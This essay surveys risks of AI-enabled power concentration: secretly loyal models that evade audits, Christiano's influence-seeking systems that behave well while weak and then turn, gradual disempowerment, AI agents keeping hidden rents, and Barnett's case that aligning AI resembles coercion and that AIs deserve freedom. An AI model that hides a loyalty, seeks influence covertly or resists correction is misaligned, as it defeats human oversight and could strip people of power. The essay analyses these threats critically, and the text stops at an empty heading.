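An AI system has already favoured a particular person in one mild case. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, in July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company said this was unintended and resulted from what the model knew about its own origins. The episode shows that a widely used model can defer to one person without telling its users. It provides little evidence about whether a deliberate loyalty could survive serious scrutiny, because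 outsiders noticed Grok's behaviour soon after the release.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a secret loyalty in a model and found that black-box audits mostly missed it, while checks of the training data did better. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that markets and public criticism may be able to deal with a loyalty a company admits to, but that a hidden one calls for technical defences.

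*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) is more optimistic about defence. It argues that hidden loyalties are easier to guard against than misalignment because the person planning them must tell an AI system what to do, probably in plain language. Defenders can therefore monitor what people ask for even if they can no longer follow what the AI does. Auditors could also test a model for loyalty to each suspected principal, because the list is short. The essay counts about 25 high-priority principals among senior officials and company leaders, or 500 to 2,000 if technical insiders are included. A loyalty planted at one laboratory would probably be absent from its rivals' models, so models from different companies could check each other's work, whereas misalignment might affect all of them at once.

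These advantages are real, but they shrink as the danger grows. According to the essay, one company will more likely than not pull ahead of all the others, which would leave no equal to check its models. The people on the short list also include those in charge of the monitoring. A chief executive who can demand unmonitored access to the best model can avoid leaving a record that would expose him.

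### Rules, shared access and audits

Davidson and colleagues want developers to write rules against coups into their contracts with governments and into their model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave. AI systems would have to follow the law and refuse to help anyone bypass security or plant a hidden loyalty. The rules would also bar government AI from serving a political party's interests and prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI for a coup. More tentatively, they suggest that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens.

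Anthropic has adopted a rule of this kind in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document it uses to train its models. The passage, quoted in the California Law Review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters and tells it not to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. If training works as intended, this restores the kind of check that stopped the Soviet plotters. But Anthropic can still change the document. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi observes that the American constitution is strong partly because it is hard to amend, though he thinks it is much too early to make Anthropic's equally rigid. Flexibility is sensible while so many of the document's ideas are untested, but it means the rule offers the least protection against Anthropic's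 own leaders.

Sharing access to powerful AI would prevent a few people from gaining a large advantage, but it could also help terrorists and hostile states. The report therefore treats different capabilities differently:

| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Political strategy and general office work | The public, where possible |
| Hacking | At first, only people who protect critical systems |
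| AI research | Many employees, as well as outside auditors |
| Weapons research | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |

*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* applies this concern to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly. It argues that such a model reduces the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption, which makes some kinds of coup more plausible. Disrupting a state is much less than controlling one, but the case shows that access is a difficult problem, because withholding a model keeps it from criminals but also gives the people who still have it a larger advantage over everyone else.

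Davidson and colleagues recommend audits by independent examiners with access to a model's internal workings, its training data and the full history of its code. They also recommend that developers store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that others can tell if someone has altered it. Researchers who study hidden loyalties have to create models that have them, so an AI system that refused all requests to do this would obstruct defenders as well as attackers. The report therefore suggests allowing this work, logging it, and checking it against each person's official duties.

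A determined leader might remove these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues answer that a government cannot by itself rewrite a contract with an AI company, and that other powerful people would resist losing their oversight. They also think many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity came along, as it did for Reeves. That seems plausible, but nobody can test it in advance. At least one chief executive, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, acknowledges the problem. He included "misuse for seizing power" among the main dangers of AI in a January 2026 essay, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*. He also told a podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in the industry, as Fortune (2026) reported. Such statements are easy to make, and binding limits on his own authority would be much better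 evidence of concern.

### Why better alignment would not solve it

A well-aligned AI system will help the people who direct it carry out a coup if they intend one. Better alignment could make a coup more likely, because nobody would want to rely on an AI army that might misunderstand its orders or pursue its own aims. Giving a model a hidden loyalty is also an alignment problem. Someone who tries to make a model subtly favour one government might get one that openly praises dictators, and better training methods would help prevent this.

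Alignment could also make the resulting regime last longer. Dictators grow old and fall out with their generals, and their successors often change course. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI systems could keep pursuing a ruler's goals long into the future. But if the systems were secretly misaligned, they might later take power from the ruler, turning a human coup into an AI takeover.

Developers could instead align AI systems with the law or the public interest, so that they refuse illegitimate orders by design. But these systems will sometimes refuse legitimate orders by mistake, so someone must be able to retrain them. Anyone with that ability could also retrain them to obey illegitimate orders. If nobody can retrain them, however, nobody can repair a misaligned system. Requiring several independent bodies to approve any retraining would reduce both dangers, but only while those bodies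 stayed independent.

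## Gradual disempowerment through economy, culture and state

In the model of gradual disempowerment, companies, governments and individuals replace human work and judgement with AI, one reasonable decision at a time, until humans can no longer control what happens to them. Unlike a coup, this does not require anyone who wants to seize power. It could happen even if the AI systems are obedient and the people who use them mean well.

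### Christiano's two failures

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) set out an early version of this idea. He described two failures that could follow if developers never learned to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He thought a powerful AI system was unlikely to surprise its creators and quickly overpower everyone.

One failure arises because trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, but not for goals they can't. An AI system can try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work. It can't learn in the same way to help Bob decide whether Alice would make his society better, because nobody can score the answer. As AI improves, institutions get much better at reaching measurable goals, which slowly drift away from what people wanted. Police forces reduce the number of reported crimes, eventually by suppressing complaints.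 Companies raise profits, eventually by manipulating customers and regulators. For a while people notice and choose better measures. In the end, choosing them also becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand the task to systems that pursue yet another measure. Christiano expects people to get richer for some time while this happens, which would make it hard to agree that anything was wrong.

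The other failure comes from AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that seeks influence will score well because good work is a good way to get it. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. They could be common, because many goals give a system a reason to seek influence. But training changes a system in small steps, and it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to seek influence effectively. If influence-seeking systems appeared, they would behave well while they were weak, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. They would stop behaving well when a war or a serious cyberattack made many automated systems fail together and people could no longer recover. People could also lose control quietly, with military leaders giving an order one day and finding that nobody carries it out.

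Influence-seeking would therefore end in a takeover after a long period of growing dependence. The measurement failure might never have a decisive moment.

### Harms that accumulate

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) turns this contrast into two general hypotheses about how AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. On the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence causes an abrupt catastrophe. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society over time until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

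Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos and propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Distrust prevents governments from working together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars that none of the earlier harms could have caused alone.

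The weak point is the claim that people could not recover, since humanity has survived the collapse of many civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This explains why a collapse might be global, but not why it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years.

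*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a better reason to expect a permanent loss. In its account, the economy and the state keep working, perhaps better than before, but no longer need people.

### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states mostly produce things people want, despite terrible exceptions. They give two reasons. First, people deliberately steer institutions through actions such as voting, choosing what to buy and going on strike. Second, institutions depend on human work and thought, so they cannot let people fare too badly for too long. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it. It has set some limit even on totalitarian governments, which needed people to staff their police.

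If AI does the work, institutions have less reason to look after people. People also become less able to steer institutions deliberately. A strike, for example, only puts pressure on an employer who needs the strikers' labor. AI can also help institutions do more of the harmful things they already profit from.

Gradual disempowerment could happen without a sudden jump in capability or AI systems that seek power, but it does require AI to become better or cheaper than people at almost everything, which is a strong assumption. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into other work. Kulveit and colleagues argue, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, that AI could do that other work too.

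### Economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour. Most people can buy coffee because somebody pays them to work, and companies produce coffee because people can buy it. If companies pay for AI instead of workers, most people lose the income that gives them a say in what the economy produces.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies in this direction even if their managers would prefer to keep people. A human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing. Employers must also follow wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions, while few comparable rules apply to AI. Expectations add to the pressure, because students who think AI will soon do accountancy have less reason to study it. A shortage of accountants then gives companies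 another reason to use AI.

The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or public payments but control a shrinking share of an economy that mostly serves AI operations. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that he expects relative disempowerment to come first and perhaps last a long time. Absolute disempowerment would come after the machine economy had doubled many times and some basic resource had run short. An acre of land that kept one family alive could then support computing that others valued far more.

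An obvious objection is that humans will own the AI systems and receive the profits. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* attributes a version of this to the economist Tyler Cowen. It replies that many owners will let their systems act independently, because those who insist on controlling every decision will lose to those who don't. Duvenaud compares humans to the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but saw most of the new industrial wealth go to other people. He admits that he has no conclusive argument that humans would fail to keep even a small share of a machine economy. The aristocrats are a much better example of relative than of absolute disempowerment, since many stayed rich for generations after losing their dominance.

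### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, for beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media, and treat it as something that evolves. An idea can spread from person to person even while harming those who hold it, but an ideology that ruins its followers' communities usually disappears along with them. AI systems can now write texts and choose what people see, and they increasingly exchange messages with one another. If ideas can spread through machines, an ideology could survive despite doing terrible harm to humans.

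Their example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can produce similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1. Sydney did little harm, and it spread largely because people found it fascinating, so it is only a partial example of culture escaping human selection.

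People have good reasons to let AI into their culture. It offers patience and affection that many cannot get from others, and it can produce stories or songs to suit one person's taste very cheaply. The danger is partly that this change could happen quickly. Societies took decades to become more aware of problems such as spam and online radicalisation, and they may have much less time to learn to handle AI companions designed to be irresistible.

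Relative disempowerment might not look like decline. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have little influence on the surrounding society even though their artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever. The cultural part of the argument is the hardest to test because culture also shapes what people want. If people come to prefer AI-made culture, it is hard to tell whether they have lost influence or changed their minds.

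### State

Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states' need for taxes, soldiers and officials helped make governments more responsive to their citizens. Duvenaud similarly says that being needed limits how bad people's lives can get. Governments that wanted productive workers and motivated armies had a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in education, and both countries became democracies after about two generations.

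AI could reduce each of these needs. If most taxes came from AI profits, a government would depend less on its citizens' skills and prosperity. Automating the police and the army, even just to save money, would remove the officers whose refusals can stop a coup, and AI surveillance could help a government end protests before they grew. AI could also draft and interpret laws until they were too complicated for people to follow without its help. Elections would continue and politicians would still sign the laws, but they would rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what those laws meant. A state that refused to rely on AI in these ways would be at a disadvantage against its rivals.

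### Why one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies can influence the state and public opinion, which could keep the state from restraining the economy and the public from restraining the state. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to shape laws and public attitudes. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers with AI could use their money to defend the practice.

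Some remedies only move the problem from the economy or culture to the state. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income. People can still buy what they need, but they rely on a government that no longer needs them, so their prosperity is only as secure as their political rights. Similarly, a government that regulates AI content to protect its citizens from manipulation gains more power over what they read and believe.

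Duvenaud adds that politics would become nastier if people lived on a fixed pot of public money, because one group's gain would be another's loss. People without jobs would have much more time to protest. Governments can tolerate road blockades when most people have to go to work, but he thinks a state would collapse if it allowed them when 30 or 40 per cent of the population had nothing else to do. He expects governments to restrict civil liberties because protest would become too effective.

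### What oil states suggest

Kulveit and colleagues support their argument about the state with the example of rentier states, which get their income from sources such as oil instead of taxing their citizens' work. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and they need less from everyone else.

Kuwait fits this description well. Oil provides roughly 90 per cent of the government's revenue. Citizens pay no personal income tax, and about four in five of those who work have public sector jobs. Foreigners make up around two thirds of the population and do most of the work in private companies. Kuwait had an elected parliament, unusually outspoken for the region, but in May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Parliament had been in conflict with the government for years, so oil was not the only cause, but oil revenue meant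 the emir did not need taxpayers' consent to fund the government. Most Kuwaiti citizens also live comfortably, as people would under relative disempowerment.

Norway has a great deal of oil and gas and is one of the most democratic countries in the world. It puts the state's petroleum income into a fund worth around two trillion dollars and aims to spend only about 3 per cent of the fund's value each year. That spending covers between a fifth and a quarter of the government's budget. Most of the rest comes from ordinary taxes, so the state still depends on people's work. Norway also had old democratic institutions when it discovered oil in 1969, having introduced universal suffrage in 1913.

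A democracy that received huge revenues from AI could set up a fund like Norway's, and it too might have strong institutions from the start. But if AI had made most human work worthless, it could not rely on taxing workers, as Norway does. Norway's experience therefore shows that a windfall need not destroy a democracy, but it isn't evidence that a democracy would survive without workers.

Researchers disagree about whether oil wealth promotes authoritarian rule. The political scientist Michael Ross has found that oil has made authoritarian governments more durable, especially since about 1980. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for resource wealth to cause authoritarian rule. The analogy with AI is also imperfect. An oil state still needs human police officers and soldiers, whereas a fully automated state would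 not. But a ruler can control an oil field fairly easily, while AI revenue might come from many companies with political influence of their own.

### Would aligned AI prevent it?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could be disempowered even if every AI system did what its user intended. For example, a company's system can increase profits and a ministry's system can cut costs, yet together they can leave people with less influence than any of the users wanted.

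Critics reply that a capable and truly aligned adviser would warn its user of a coming loss of control. Shareholders and ministers want to keep control of their companies and ministries, and with good advice each could protect their own position even without a general agreement. Their advisers could also negotiate such agreements much faster than people can. On this view, humans could lose all control only if alignment had failed, and the more realistic danger is that a few humans end up with most of the power.

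The reply works better against the idea that nobody would notice than against the problem of competition. If only half the companies in an industry let their advisers negotiate a limit on automation, the limit will probably fail, however good the advice. A company whose managers spend a day discussing each recommendation may lose to one whose AI acts within seconds. Good advice also cannot help people who would knowingly give up influence in twenty years for profit now. And many of the most powerful systems would serve institutions, so a government's AI system might refuse to help citizens reform that government.

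Much therefore depends on how much it costs to keep humans in control. If it cost a company 1 per cent of its output, governments could probably enforce it or pay for it, but if it cost half, companies would be strongly tempted to cheat. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* argues that limiting the use of AI would need far more coordination than pausing its development, because many more people would have to comply.

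Even if the critics are right, most people could still lose their influence to a small group of owners and officials rather than to AI systems. Duvenaud thinks society will most likely go partway down this path before alignment fails or a much faster takeover happens. The gradual losses would then matter mainly because they left fewer people able to resist.

### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that these scenarios treat people as onlookers. He says that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse it. People have organised against technologies that threatened them before. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the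 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on AI.

Jedlička expects similar conflicts over AI, perhaps between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the industry, and radicals who have lost their jobs or their autonomy. Many of the people at risk this time are highly skilled and may find it easier to organise. He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union, for example, might cushion job losses better than the United States, so disempowerment need not be global.

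His most original idea is the "social singularity", a sudden break in social development that happens because people expect a technological threshold such as an intelligence explosion. It occurs when their reaction becomes strong enough to change how companies develop AI or how governments control it. This could happen before anyone reaches the threshold and could prevent anyone from ever reaching it, so a forecast of superintelligence could make itself false.

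These scenarios include resistance, which their authors expect to lose, so the charge that the scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback is too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and mentions negative feedback that might eventually fail to contain the damage, and her scenario includes protests, riots and wars. Christiano expects popular movements for reform and expects some states to slow down. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes and revolution, and Duvenaud predicts huge protests.

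Jedlička asks, more convincingly, why resistance should fail everywhere. Christiano answers that states which slow down will fall behind economically and militarily. This is plausible for great powers in an arms race, but some countries have long accepted slower growth in return for social protection without falling to their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues' argument relies on AI surveillance and policing to suppress revolts, which assumes that governments will already have these systems when serious unrest begins. If the unrest comes earlier, the outcome is much less certain.

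His historical examples support his case less well. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI, but the studios still needed them. Workers who won voting rights and welfare states also had leverage, because they could stop production or refuse to fight. People would lose that leverage in Kulveit and colleagues' model, so past victories are weak evidence about a world where nobody needs human labour. They do suggest that people have a good chance of changing course while their work still matters.

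Jedlička concedes that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, that governments might suppress a revolt and become stronger as a result, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. He also gives no way to tell when a reaction is about to become a social singularity. His critique therefore weakens the claim that gradual disempowerment is the default outcome, especially in the early years, but it does not refute the basic mechanism.

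### Is human labour becoming less necessary?

The best-known evidence concerns young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used American payroll records to compare jobs more and less exposed to AI. In August 2025 they reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, such as software development, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations had not seen a similar decline. In their August 2026 update, the gap between the young workers and their peers was 19 per cent, but they found no widespread displacement.

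A rival explanation is that AI had little to do with it. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic cut back, which hit junior programmers especially hard. The Stanford economists tried to account for this by comparing workers within the same company. That removes shocks that affect all of a company's staff equally, but it can't rule out that companies short of money stopped hiring beginners first. The gap persisted in 2026, which makes it somewhat less likely that a temporary correction explains all of it. The true cause may hardly matter for politics because, as Jedlička notes, people will act on whatever they believe caused the layoffs.

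These figures do not show that the economy needs people less overall. Kulveit and colleagues themselves report that labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Some official measures show a fall of several percentage points since about 2000, but much of that came before modern AI. The decline in junior jobs could still matter, since a company that trains no beginners will eventually have few experienced staff and more reason to rely on AI.

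Healthy wages also don't prove that the model is wrong. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection, based on work by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has automated every task. While many tasks still need people, AI makes those people more productive and their work more valuable. Once too few such tasks are left, workers have to compete for them or accept pay equal to what a machine would cost. The early stage looks the same as an ordinary technological change that makes everyone richer, so we cannot tell from wages alone which is happening.

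### Measuring and protecting human influence

Kulveit and colleagues therefore want to measure human influence more directly. They suggest the following indicators, among others:

- **Economy:** AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; the share of major company decisions that AI makes; and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.
- **Culture:** the share of popular content that people create, and how many people have close relationships with AI.
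- **State:** how complicated laws have become, how far AI takes part in policing, courts and policy, and whether voters can still change what governments do.

Some of these measures would be hard to interpret. Laws became longer and more complicated long before AI, and a manager who approves every AI recommendation without reading it would still count as a human decision-maker. A better test might be how often people overrule AI advice and whether anything changes when they do. Kulveit and colleagues also ask how a loss of human influence in one area affects the others, such as whether companies use AI profits to lobby against limits on AI.

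*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes limiting AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting the assets AI systems can own, and taxing AI revenue to support people and pay for human participation in important fields. It argues that these measures would probably be mostly stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a rule the more money it costs them, and countries that adopt strict rules alone could fall behind countries that don't. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* adds that an AI system barred from owning property could pay a person to own it for the system. Human overseers might also approve whatever they saw, because they knew they understood less than the AI and could lose their jobs for slowing it down.

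Other proposals would strengthen people instead of restricting AI. Governments could develop faster and more representative forms of democracy, and require AI to produce laws and decisions that people can understand. Each person could have an AI delegate capable of defending their interests against opposing AI systems. Delegates would be useful only if they were well aligned, so this proposal depends on the technical work that Kulveit and colleagues consider insufficient by itself. Better forecasting could warn people before they gave up something they could not get back. Kulveit and colleagues also call for research into how whole societies of people and AI systems could keep serving human interests. They say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, or even an attractive picture of how people would keep real influence in a world full of highly capable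 AI.

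## Whether losing first place lawfully would be a catastrophe

Some writers accept that AI systems may end up with most of the world's wealth and power, but don't think this would necessarily be a disaster. Robin Hanson, the economist who debated sudden takeover with Yudkowsky, thinks humans could lose first place and still live well. Matthew Barnett goes further and thinks a peaceful change of this kind would probably be good. Both are imagining AI systems that gain power through work, trade and legal rights.

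### Who would get richer

In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson expects many organisations to supply competing AI systems under ordinary law. He divides the world into three groups: the AI systems, the people who own AI or the things it needs (such as hardware, energy, patents and land), and everyone else. If all three save at similar rates and suffer similar rates of theft, AI systems and owners will grow richer relative to everyone else as AI becomes more valuable.

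Almost everyone alive today belongs to the last group. Hanson accepts that a sudden change could take away their wages, and that most humans might starve without enough charity. He proposes insurance that pays out from a worldwide portfolio of AI-related assets, but only if AI suddenly takes most jobs. He prefers this to a basic income funded by local taxes, because a few countries might have most of the AI industry. But the people who most need the insurance may be unable to afford it, and he relies on benefactors to help them. By contrast, *Capital in the 22nd Century* argues that under full automation, a steep worldwide tax on capital could be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich become far more generous.

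AI systems could also overtake their human owners. Hanson thinks this plausible if they are more patient or more productive than humans, or better protected from theft. Suppose humans start with 99 per cent of all wealth, which grows by 5 per cent a year, while AI systems start with 1 per cent, which grows by 15 per cent. If total wealth starts at 100, the figures are:

| Year | Human wealth | AI wealth | AI share |
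|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 20 | 263 | 16 | 6% |
| 40 | 697 | 268 | 28% |
| 60 | 1,849 | 4,384 | 70% |
| 100 | 13,019 | about 1,174,000 | 99% |

After 60 years humans are almost 19 times richer than at the start, yet AI systems hold 70 per cent of total wealth. Humans never get poorer in absolute terms, and for the first 20 years their share hardly changes.

The result depends on the gap between the two growth rates. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an argument about inequality among humans in which everyone has equally good AI investment advisers and so earns the same return. Nobody's share would then change. But humans' share would still shrink if they spent more of their returns than AI systems did. If both groups earned 15 per cent and humans spent two thirds of their return while AI systems reinvested everything, the table would be the same.

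It is less clear how AI systems would get their first 1 per cent. The law does not currently let them own anything. Even if it did, Hanson expects their wages to stay close to the cost of running them, because anyone could cheaply make more copies. Barnett thinks wages could stay higher until AI workers became plentiful. AI systems might also gain wealth by keeping some of what they manage for others.

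### What an agent can keep

In economics, an agent is someone who acts for another person in return for pay. An agency rent is the extra pay agents can keep because their employer can't see everything they know and do. Suppose a job costs some contractors £60 and others £80, and the employer can't tell which kind he is hiring. To be sure of getting the job done he must offer £80, so a £60 contractor keeps £20 as a rent. If the employer could see that contractor's costs, he would offer £60 and there would be no rent. A commenter on *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* makes the same point about effort, arguing that an employer with perfect monitoring could punish all shirking.

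AI systems that run companies for humans who barely understand the work could collect large rents. Hanson expects owners to limit this with incentives, as they do with human managers. He does not expect the catastrophe that Christiano described, in which people lose control to systems that pursue the wrong goals. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he argues that rents should grow roughly in line with the value that agents produce. If AI managers keep 10 per cent of output, and output grows from 100 to 1,000, the amount left for owners rises from 90 to 900.

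He adds that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, which makes them infinitely smart, and still find only modest rents. His example is a 12-year-old monarch who needs ministers to run the kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child does worse when the ministers are more capable.

In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong replies that advisers have deposed many rulers, adults as well as children. One reader points out that a list of deposed rulers leaves out those who kept their thrones. The reader adds that if advisers deposed child rulers no more often than adult ones, that would be some evidence that a gap in wisdom doesn't make delegation more dangerous.

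Hanson is right that the burden of proof lies with people who think AI agents are a special case. But he claims that smarter agents cause no more trouble "all else equal", and other things would probably not be equal. He lists conditions that make agency problems worse, including hidden actions, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can easily coordinate. More capable AI could worsen all of these. Owners would understand less of their AI's work, and copies of one model might coordinate better than human managers do.

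### Barnett and the displaced aristocrats

Barnett distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which humans lose most of their relative wealth, prestige and authority but go on living safely alongside AI. Like Duvenaud, he compares humans to the landowners of the Industrial Revolution, an analogy he takes from Beren Millidge. The landowners lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, but Barnett stresses that many of them stayed comfortable or grew richer.

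Millidge himself uses the comparison mainly as a warning. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, he says the landowners owned almost everything at the start but did not stay on top, because most new wealth came from factories and railways, which industrialists understood much better, and because no investor can buy a share of every promising new business. Some of the gains therefore leak to newcomers in every round of growth. In his simple model, a leak of 1 per cent a round halves the old elite's share after about 69 rounds. He suspects incumbents today keep less than half of new value, and a leak of 50 per cent would leave them with under 1 per cent after seven rounds.

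The model assumes that the newcomers work for themselves and that the old elite gets none of the gains. One reader objected that well-aligned AI would be like many of the industrialists and workers dedicating themselves to enriching the aristocrats. Millidge proposes preventing AI systems from becoming independent agents with their own long-term plans.

Barnett's case is also moral. We let children grow up and use their freedom to become powerful, and he sees no good reason to deny this to an AI system with a similarly sophisticated mind just because it is not biological. He asks us to imagine people genetically engineered only to serve their parents, whose parents forcibly rewrite any preferences that get in the way. Most of us would be horrified, but he thinks much alignment work treats AI similarly. He also makes a practical case for legal freedom in *Consider granting AIs freedom*.

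The moral argument depends on future AI systems having preferences or experiences that matter. Barnett thinks they probably will, but nobody knows how to check. When a reader of Millidge's essay made a similar argument, another asked, "can I have all your stuff?" If people can learn to value whoever wins, no outcome counts as a loss. Barnett would still think it bad if AI systems left a large fraction of humans destitute, so the dispute is over whether a peaceful transition would avoid that.

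### Two aristocracies

Matthew Bond and Julien Morton of London South Bank University studied British hereditary peers who died between 1858 and 2018, using probate records, which show what people owned at death. They report in *The British aristocracy*, published in The Conversation, that peers' average wealth in today's money fell from over £20 million in the early twentieth century to about £5 million after the Second World War, then rose to nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis. The records leave out family trusts, so the true figures are higher. On average, peers stayed among the richest 1 per cent in the country. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) reports that their estates have returned to Victorian levels in real but not relative terms, which is roughly what Barnett's analogy implies for humans.

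However, Millidge's explanation fits the British case less well. Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, find that the decline began only after the First World War and had no link to farmland prices. They infer that peers had already moved much of their money out of land. Peers then lost ground along with other rich people, as the top rate of inheritance tax rose from 20 per cent in 1919 to 80 per cent by 1950. Peers seem to have adapted well to the industrial economy, and politics probably hurt them more than competition did.

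Their political power shrank too when the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911. They still have some influence. The British Sociological Association reports that hereditary peers are almost 300 times more likely than other people to appear in a reference work on people who shaped British life, but this measures prominence, which may have little to do with power.

The Russian nobility lost its estates in November 1917, when the Bolsheviks abolished private ownership of land without compensation. The constitution of 1918 took the vote away from rentiers, people who lived on income such as interest or rent. Many nobles fled, and many of those who stayed went to prison or were killed. If AI did all the work, every human with an income from property would be in the position of those rentiers.

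British peers and Russian nobles both owned a great deal before they lost power. The peers stayed comfortable because the people who gained power after them still respected private property. The Bolsheviks did not, so the Russian nobles lost their comfortable lives. Humans who lost first place to AIs could not be sure that the AIs would respect their property.

### Land and energy

AI systems could obey every law and still cause what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, by outbidding people for necessities such as land and energy. In the table, total wealth grows 62-fold in 60 years. If land prices rose just as fast, humans with 19 times as much money could buy only about 30 per cent as much land as before.

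Barnett replies that AI will create so much wealth that providing for everyone will be easy. He expects people to live on dividends, welfare payments, charity, help from relatives, and jobs where customers prefer a human. Landowners would also gain from rising prices, and nobody could force them to sell. Millidge thinks humans will probably keep political power on Earth longer than economic power, so governments could share out some of the surplus. He also thinks AI systems might find it easier to expand elsewhere than to compete with humans for resources.

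This is a good reply for people who own property or live in a generous state. Others would depend on charity, even though humanity as a whole would be richer than ever.

### Whether property would last

Property rights might not survive once the owners stopped being useful. Hanson points out that working adults could already kill retirees and take their savings, but do not. He thinks the main reasons are legal punishment and social disapproval. Anyone who took part in one such seizure would also have to fear being a victim of the next. But workers have a reason to protect retirees because they expect to grow old themselves, and AI systems would have no equivalent reason to protect humans.

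Guive Assadi's version of the argument avoids this difficulty. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he argues that AI systems would not rob humans because doing so would undermine a property system that is very valuable to the AI systems themselves. An AI system that expected newer ones to overtake it would have its own reasons to protect obsolete owners.

Assadi concedes in *The case for AI property rights* that the argument works only if AIs would lose more than they gained by switching to a different system of property rights. He names three alternatives: property rights for a single superintelligence, for beings with superhuman powers of coordination, or for AIs alone. A very fast takeoff could therefore defeat the argument, because one dominant AI would have nobody else to fear and no need for the existing economy.

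The interview also discusses the British settlement of Tasmania, a hard case for this view. Within about 30 years of the first settlement in 1803, violence and disease had killed most Aboriginal Tasmanians, and the colonial government had moved nearly all the survivors to islands off the coast. Settlers continued to respect one another's property while disregarding Aboriginal ownership.

The best answer is that humans, unlike the Tasmanians, would start out owning most of the shares, loans and contracts that AI systems also relied on, so cancelling human claims would cause chaos. This protection would weaken as the human share fell. In the table, humans still own 72 per cent of everything after 40 years but only about 1 per cent after 100. AI systems with political influence could also take human wealth through taxes, much as British governments taxed large inheritances without abolishing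 private property.

### Living at a master's mercy

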